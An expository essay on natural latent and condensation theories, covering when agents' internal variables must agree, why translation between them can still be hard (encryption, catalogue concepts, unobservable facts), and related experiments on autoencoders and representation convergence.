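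A transformer, the design behind most current language models, computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at every layer and stores them in a cache. Later tokens draw on the past only through this cache, so it also mediates between past and future. It is a much less interesting mediator, though, because it grows with the text and, barring unusual coincidences, one can work out nearly the entire text from it. With 12 layers and 768 numbers in each key and value, a transformer stores 18,432 numbers per token, whereas 16 bits are enough to identify one of 50,000 tokens.

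Such a transformer is very nearly the Bob who uses X1 as his latent. The theorem still applies and implies that the cache determines any variable of Alice's that past and future each reveal. But Alice's variable is by assumption a function of the text so far, so anyone with the text can compute it by running Alice's model. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that the transformer has computed anything like it.

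A stronger conclusion would require starting from a smaller part of the network, such as the numbers it computes at a single position. The last embedding at that position mediates between the past and the next token, but generally not between the past and the rest of the future, because the network can also use other positions when it predicts later tokens. Someone would have to measure the mediation error, and each bit of error weakens the guarantee by one bit.

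Wentworth discourages applying the theory directly to language models. When a reader of the September 2025 paper asked him about the path to AI safety, he replied that people who try this are probably "very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and agency. He plans to work out the core theory of agency before putting it into practice.

### Learning what two views share

A few methods train networks to find redundant variables. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, use pairs of images that show related scenes. Their network is trained to compress each image into a common part and a part unique to that image, then rebuild both images. Training also penalizes any difference between the common part computed from the first image and the one computed from the second. This penalty makes the redundancy condition a training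 goal, with some noise allowed in the latent.

In one test, the images in each pair showed the same three-dimensional shape, but each had its own floor, wall and object colours. In another, the pairs showed flat shapes that differed only in position. The network sorted the factors correctly in both tests. Kleinman and colleagues also prove that, with a sufficiently flexible network, the method recovers the most informative variable that both views reveal, though it may not separate the individual factors within the common part.

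The method doesn't require mediation, but the test images satisfied it. The researchers drew the unique factors independently, so the shared factors explain everything the two images have in common. Each pair has the same structure as X1 = (S, A) and X2 = (S, B), with pictures in place of digits, so it has an exact natural latent. The tests show that a network can learn an exact natural latent when one exists, but photographs of real scenes may have only approximate ones.

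de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, work on a practical problem with the same structure. A camera sends compressed images to receivers that perform two different tasks, such as detecting objects and outlining regions. The camera uses one common channel for what both tasks need and a private channel for each task. One wants to send few bits in total, and also to have each receiver take in few bits. Since both receivers read the common channel, its bits count twice in the total received.

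The two kinds of waste in such a system are exactly the two errors of a natural latent. We can check this in the running example. If one receiver must recover X1 and the other X2, with no loss, at least 3 bits have to be sent and at least 4 received.

| Common channel carries | Bits sent | Bits received | Mediation error | Total redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (S, A) | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
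| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| (S, whether A = B) | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The excess in bits sent is the mediation error, and the excess in bits received is the total redundancy error in its stochastic form. These equalities hold for any latent if the codes are as short as possible. A system with no excess of either kind therefore needs an exact natural latent, but de Andrade and colleagues find that the common information often can't be completely isolated. Their training goal lets the designer choose between the two kinds of excess. Across pairs of tasks on six vision benchmarks, their system had substantially less redundancy than separate codes for the two tasks.

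This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring natural latents in trained networks. The measurement is indirect, because the networks discard information that the tasks don't need, and their codes only approximate the shortest ones. They also learned to separate common information because the designers rewarded them for it. No published study seems to have chosen two observables and measured both the mediation and the redundancy errors of an ordinary trained network's internal variables.

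### Why similar representations are not enough

The best-known evidence that networks converge comes instead from comparing which inputs they treat as similar to each other. In 2024, Huh and colleagues drew on such comparisons, including some between vision models trained on photographs and language models trained on text, in proposing the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, networks with different objectives and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

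Ziyin and Chuang's *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* proves that convergence occurs in one simple kind of network, a deep linear network placed between two fixed, invertible transformations. A deep linear network has many layers but can compute only linear functions. When two of these networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights after each small random sample of data, every pair of layers ends up with the same representation, up to a rotation and a change of scale. This holds even if the networks differ in width, depth and training data.

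Most of the solutions that fit the data equally well don't have this property. The training method finds the ones that do because its small, noisy steps in effect penalize the others. The proof gives six ways convergence can fail, including unrelated training data and training on all the data at once, which removes the noise. It doesn't establish the general hypothesis because it covers linear networks, and practical networks are nonlinear.

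The proof uses none of the premises of the natural latent theorems. Different representations can give equally good predictions, and the training process determines which one a network learns. Two networks can therefore have matching representations because they learned in the same way, whether or not those representations are mediators or redunds.

Shared data could have a similar effect. One critic of the convergence hypotheses accepts Wentworth and Lorell's theorems but argues that current networks all learn from photographs, text and code that people made, so they may be converging on the human-scale world as people record it. A defender could reply that convergence should become more general as the data become more varied, but the critic answers that satellite images and medical scans also come from instruments people designed to record what they thought worth recording. In the theorems'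 terms, the networks receive much the same observables, already divided in much the same way. Networks trained on data from very different scales or instruments would test the hypotheses better than more networks trained on photographs.

Representations that are similar on average can also differ on particular inputs. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) trained a predictor on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to forecast where different models' representations would disagree. Without retraining, the predictor also worked on other data, though better on some kinds than others. The tests included nine other data sets, four altered versions of ImageNet and five levels of added noise. Predictable disagreement is helpful because Alice could learn in advance where a translation is likely to fail.

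The running example shows that a similarity score tells us little about whether agents meet the premises. If Alice and Bob both use (S, A) as their latent, their representations match perfectly, but the latent isn't natural. Now suppose each string has a thousand private digits, Alice's latent is S alone, and Bob's is S plus all the private digits of the first string. Alice's latent is natural, and Bob's determines it exactly. But S is only one of the 1,001 digits in Bob's latent, so a score that compares which inputs each agent treats as similar would be close to zero.

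## What the theorems do not say about finding and using a shared latent

When S is one digit among the 1,001 in Bob's latent, the theorem guarantees only that some function picks it out, which may not be enough for Alice. A reader of the September 2025 paper described one way to use the result. In this scenario, a human has a natural latent she cares about, an AI has latents that mediate, and the two agree about some future observables. The AI looks at those observables, and the human then works out her latent from the AI's without looking herself. Wentworth replied that updates like these could well run into the problem of agents who only nearly agree. Even if they don't, and every premise holds, Alice still has to compute the translation, and Bob's latents have to cover the parts of the world she cares about.

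### A function nobody can compute

Suppose each string in the running example has 127 private digits instead of one, so that X1 and X2 are 128 digits long and still share only S. Bob encrypts X1 with a standard cipher and a fixed 128-bit key, and uses the result as his latent, ΛB. Because the key is fixed, the cipher turns different strings into different outputs, so ΛB contains exactly the information in X1. It mediates with no error, and H(S|ΛB) is zero. The function g whose existence the theorem guarantees is "decrypt, then take the first digit".

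Alice can't use g without the key. At a trillion keys a second, she would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. A table of g would have 2^128 rows. If the cipher is as good as cryptographers believe, she could see millions of encrypted strings with their values of S and still only guess S for a new one. The theorems apply equally to this Bob and to one who stores X1 openly, because relabeling a latent's values one-to-one doesn't change entropy or mutual information.

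Alice can get around the cipher if she can run Bob's model. A model that generates X1 from Bob's latent must contain the decryption, including the key. Alice can set the latent to the value she wants to translate, draw one X1 from the model, and apply her own rule f1 to it. By Theorem 1, every X1 that the model could draw from that value gives the same answer, so one draw is enough. If the conditions hold only approximately, she can take several draws and use the most common answer.

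But Bob's model may run only from the observables to the latent, which the 2023 definition allows. With longer strings, Bob could use a public-key cipher. Anyone can encrypt with such a cipher, but decrypting requires a private key, which may have been discarded. Bob can then compute his latent from X1, but neither he nor Alice can recover S from it.

Nobody has a reason to expect a trained network to encrypt its latents. The example shows only that the theorem doesn't limit how hard translation can be, so being confident that it is easy requires knowing something more about Bob. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge part of this when they write that natural latents make translation possible in principle, but that agents who want to communicate "still need to do the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which latents.

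### A concept with no variable of its own

Bob's latent can also be readable yet have no part that corresponds to Alice's. A reviewer of the 2023 post raised the case of an agent that replaces the concept "tree" with a full catalogue of tree types. Suppose that two neighbouring plants are either both trees or both shrubs, with equal probability, and that each is then one of eight types of its kind, independently of the other. Alice's latent, "tree or shrub", is an exact natural latent over the two plants. Bob's latent is the type of the first plant, one of sixteen. It mediates because the type determines which kind both plants are, and g is a lookup table that maps oak, birch and six other types to "tree" and the remaining eight to "shrub".

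Alice can translate easily here, but Bob has no variable with the value "tree", and his plans needn't refer to one. If Alice wanted him to protect trees, she would have to list eight entries in his catalogue. If botanists later found a ninth type, the list wouldn't cover it, since the theorem concerns only the values that the two models already contain. Wentworth and Lorell don't assume that Bob was already using Alice's latent.

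Wentworth and Lorell do give two reasons to expect agents to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that must pass its information through a narrow channel will often represent it. It is also the largest redund, so a system that must handle unreliable inputs will often keep track of it. Both arguments are plausible, but they are offered as intuitions, and how much they explain depends on how tight the limits on the system are. Bob's catalogue entry takes 4 bits and "tree or shrub" takes 1. If he has 4 bits to spare and also wants to predict what the first plant looks like, he has no reason to give up the catalogue entry.

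The reviewer hoped for a theorem about agents with limited resources. It would show that such an agent, given enough data and computing power, learns a model whose parts match parts of the real process to a predictable degree, and that some of those parts stay the same as more data comes in. No theorem like this exists yet. The reviewer also knew of no answer to the question of which environments and agents produce many natural latents.

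### Too many latents to learn

Robert Adragna, who studied the background assumptions of this research as a fellow at the research group Dovetail, asked which natural latents an advanced AI system would learn. For a collection of dogs, "dog" is a natural latent. For the grey dogs with three legs, the natural latent is "dog" plus grey fur and three legs, and other subsets share other features. A collection of twenty dogs has more than a million subsets with at least two members. No system could learn a latent for every subset of a large collection, so something must determine which ones it learns.

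The count exaggerates the problem. If Alice picks dogs because they are grey, she already knows their colour, so the fact that they share it gives her no information. If she picks them before seeing them, two may turn out grey by coincidence, but one dog's colour gave her no information about the other's. A further latent requires some reason for the dogs to be alike, such as a common breed or litter. Still, there are many breeds and litters, and two agents can easily attend to different ones. If Bob has never thought about litters, he has no latent that mediates between two puppies from the same litter, so the theorem doesn't apply to that pair.

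Wentworth and Lorell's side replies to this kind of objection that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others. What cats have in common is spread over all the world's cats, while one cat's genome is spread over that cat's cells, so the genome is much less likely to matter to any particular agent. This is only a starting assumption, and an agent that often meets a particular cat has good reason to override it.

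The critic who prompted this answer was not satisfied and gave the example of a mouse, which has to avoid the local cat every time. What cats around the world have in common may not be what matters most about them to the mouse. I think both sides are right about different agents, and the disagreement shows that relevance depends on what an agent is trying to do.

Two agents with different goals can therefore have latents for few of the same things, even if they satisfy every premise of the theorems wherever they both have latents.

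### Facts that observations don't settle

The reader who proposed sending the AI ahead added a warning. People often care about things that ordinary sensors come nowhere near to settling.

The theory gives agents no reason to model things that don't affect what they observe. In the running example, the latent (S, N) includes a coin flip N that the strings carry no information about. The mathematics would be the same if N were whether a patient who can't communicate is in pain, as long as nothing Alice and Bob observe depends on it. Bob can leave N out of his model and predict exactly as well. If Alice replaces her noisy latent with a deterministic one, N drops out of her model too.

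Partial evidence may not be enough either, just as a single coin flip wasn't enough to settle which side a coin favours. Suppose a patient is in pain half the time, and two nurses each judge it correctly four times in five, independently of each other. The translation bound then allows 1.44 bits of error about a latent that contains only 1 bit.

More data solves this for some concepts. Another reader thought that statistical differences between men and women, such as a difference in average niceness, couldn't be natural latents, because nobody can work them out from one man and one woman. Wentworth answered that the latent is the average, and that the average of a large sample barely changes when one person is left out. A hundred independent judgements from each nurse would settle the question of pain in the same way. But if the patient is hiding the pain well, all the judgements will be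 wrong together. Alice would have to add a new kind of observable, such as a brain scan, and she and Bob would have to agree about that too.

Theories made for language models can have the same limitation. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves that a model's representation of a text is a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the concepts behind it, under conditions that include the text leaving almost no uncertainty about those concepts. This condition is weaker than redundancy, because the whole text may determine a concept that neither half determines alone, but it still excludes concepts that the text leaves uncertain.

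### Three boxes of donuts

In the running example, regrouping the digits was enough to remove S from Bob's latents. Wentworth expects the causal structure of the world to determine most of the grouping, by dividing the world into small regions of space and time. An agent can still choose the size of the regions, but Wentworth expects that choice to matter less.

A reader's example shows that places alone may not be enough. An office gets three boxes of donuts every day, and someone takes one donut from each. In a simplified version, all three donuts are the same size, big or small, and the first two are also the same flavour, vanilla or chocolate. The size, the shared flavour and the third donut's flavour are independent fair bits. Size is the largest redund over the three donuts, but it doesn't mediate, because the first two still share a flavour. Size and the shared flavour together mediate,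 but that flavour can't be determined from the third donut. So the three donuts have no exact natural latent, even though they share a size.

Another reader suggested treating size and flavour as separate observables, which makes size a natural latent over the three sizes. The same reader warned that nearly everything is slightly correlated with everything else, so someone who can split observables freely will find a shared part in almost any collection. A good method shouldn't find one concept that covers a mixture of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers.

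### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) handles the donuts without splitting them. Gillen and Chiang (2026) work out how condensation relates to natural latents in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*.

In condensation, an agent has a whole system of latents, and each latent has a *scope*, the set of observables it contributes to. The agent must be able to reconstruct every observable exactly from the latents that have it in their scope. To answer a question about some set Q of observables, the agent reads every latent whose scope includes at least one of them. The cost is the number of bits it reads, where each latent counts only for what it adds to the latents with larger scopes around its own:

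cost(Q) = Σ H(latent | latents with larger scopes that contain its scope) ≥ H(XQ),

where the sum runs over the latents that the agent reads, and XQ stands for the observables in Q. A condensation is perfect if the cost equals H(XQ) for every possible Q.

In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) compares this to an information desk with a shelf of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. Putting the equations in their own notebook saves work when a visitor asks about both subjects, because the clerk would otherwise carry the same material twice.

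For the donuts, the costs in bits of three ways of filing the same facts are:

| Filing system | Donut 1 | Donuts 1 and 2 | Donuts 1 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each donut separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one latent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Size for all three, one flavour for donuts 1 and 2, another for donut 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The third system is a perfect condensation. Gillen and Chiang summarise a theorem of Eisenstat's that a condensation is perfect exactly when two conditions hold. First, each observable in a latent's scope must determine the latent on its own, which is redundancy again. Second, given the latents whose scopes strictly contain its own, a latent must be independent of every other latent whose scope doesn't lie inside its own. This serves as the mediation condition.

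If Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same observables, then for every scope, Alice's latents at and above that scope, taken together, are a function of Bob's latents at and above it, and vice versa. The latents above the scope must be included. Suppose Alice files the shared flavour under donuts 1 and 2, while Bob files whether they are "big vanilla or small chocolate". Bob's condensation is also perfect, because he can work out the flavour from this and the size. But without the size, neither agent's latent for donuts 1 and 2 gives any information about the other's.

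A natural latent becomes a condensation if we give it the largest scope and file each observable under itself, which at most doubles the error. No latent lies above the largest scope, so by the agreement theorem two natural latents are functions of each other, as before. A single condensation also supplies latents for many sets of observables. The natural latent is the size for donuts 1 and 3, and the size and flavour for donuts 1 and 2. For all three donuts, size and shared flavour form a natural latent in the weaker March 2025 sense, because any two of the donuts reveal both.

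### What condensation asks of Bob

The translation theorem lets Bob use any mediator, however wasteful. Condensation also requires him to be well organised, which excludes some Bobs the theorem allows. If the Bob with the plant catalogue files the first plant's type under both plants, he must read 7 bits to answer a question about the second plant, 4 for the first plant's type and 3 for the rest of the second's. The minimum is 4. To reach it he must file "tree or shrub" separately, so he ends up with a variable for Alice's concept. The Bob who encrypts all of X1 and files it under both strings is also excluded, because he must read 255 bits to answer a question about X2, which has only 128.

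But encryption is still allowed. If the two strings shared 128 digits, Bob could encrypt just those digits, file them under both strings and have a perfect condensation that Alice can't read. Demski points out that the theory ignores how much computation the clerk has to do. Condensation therefore separates the shared information from the rest without making it any easier to decode. In a later post, *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski contrasts a person's age, which is on one line of an identity card, with the meaning of a vector in a neural network, which is often spread across the whole vector. Condensation favours the first kind of storage, but only in making it easier to fetch the right notebook, not to decode what is in it.

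The agents must still agree on the observables and how they are divided. Demski suggests thinking of observables as the questions an agent wants answered, which needn't be things it can observe directly. The patient's pain can then be an observable, as long as Alice and Bob both already have pain as a variable and agree about its probabilities. This reading doesn't help if pain is a latent, because in a perfect condensation every latent is a function of any one observable in its scope.

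Condensation requires agents to file whatever any group of observables shares, so they can't ignore the litters. This removes the problem of choosing among many latents, but the number of possible scopes becomes a problem instead. It doubles with every observable, reaching about a quadrillion for fifty observables.

### Looking for condensations that exist

Some data have no good condensation. Let the first two observables be independent fair bits, and let the third be 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Any two of the three are independent, so a latent with more than one observable in its scope can be a function of each of those observables only if it is constant. If the three bits are stored separately, answering a question about all three requires reading 3 bits, when 2 would be enough. Demski notes that in cases like this even an approximately perfect condensation may not exist.

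Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, looks for conditions loose enough for interesting data to meet them and strict enough to imply agreement. Under one of them, almost perfect condensation, a large enough number of observables from a latent's scope may determine it together, so a single observable no longer has to. In his example, the latents are the unknown biases of a collection of dice. Each observation is the sum of rolls of two of the dice, and each die has to contribute to many observations. If the scopes of different latents also differ by enough observables, the latents of two agents should match one to one. Eisenstat describes these theorems informally, and he would like less artificial examples of data they apply to.

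In other cases, we can't expect latents to match one to one. For example, suppose a random walk goes up or down by 1 at every step. Alice summarises it by its position at step 500 and at other well-chosen steps. Bob chooses different steps, including 490 and 510. Neither choice is better, and none of Bob's latents equals any of Alice's. But the positions at steps 490 and 510 determine the position at step 500 to within about 2, compared with about 22 for someone who knows only where the walk began. A few of Bob's latents thus nearly determine one of Alice's. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best result available for such data. He similarly worries that a tree and its branches in a picture may be too close in scale for two agents to divide them at the same point.

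The theory also provides no method for finding a condensation. *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) used the theory's cost function to compare methods that extract features from language models. On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal numbers into many features that are rarely active, got 86 per cent of the way to the cost of the true concepts. It also did best on the openings of children's stories. But principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, did better on a task where the shared concept was which of fifty words the model had seen earlier. The autoencoder had used its features to recognise single words, but a few coarse divisions of the fifty words were more informative.

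On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each token separately. The experiment used token positions as its observables, and the fifth token in one random passage has little to do with the fifth token in another. Kirchner doesn't conclude from this result that ordinary text has no shared concepts. Grammatical units might have worked better, but the theory leaves the choice of observables to the user.

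These experiments didn't test whether two good condensations agree. Kirchner proposes training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts with the same scopes.
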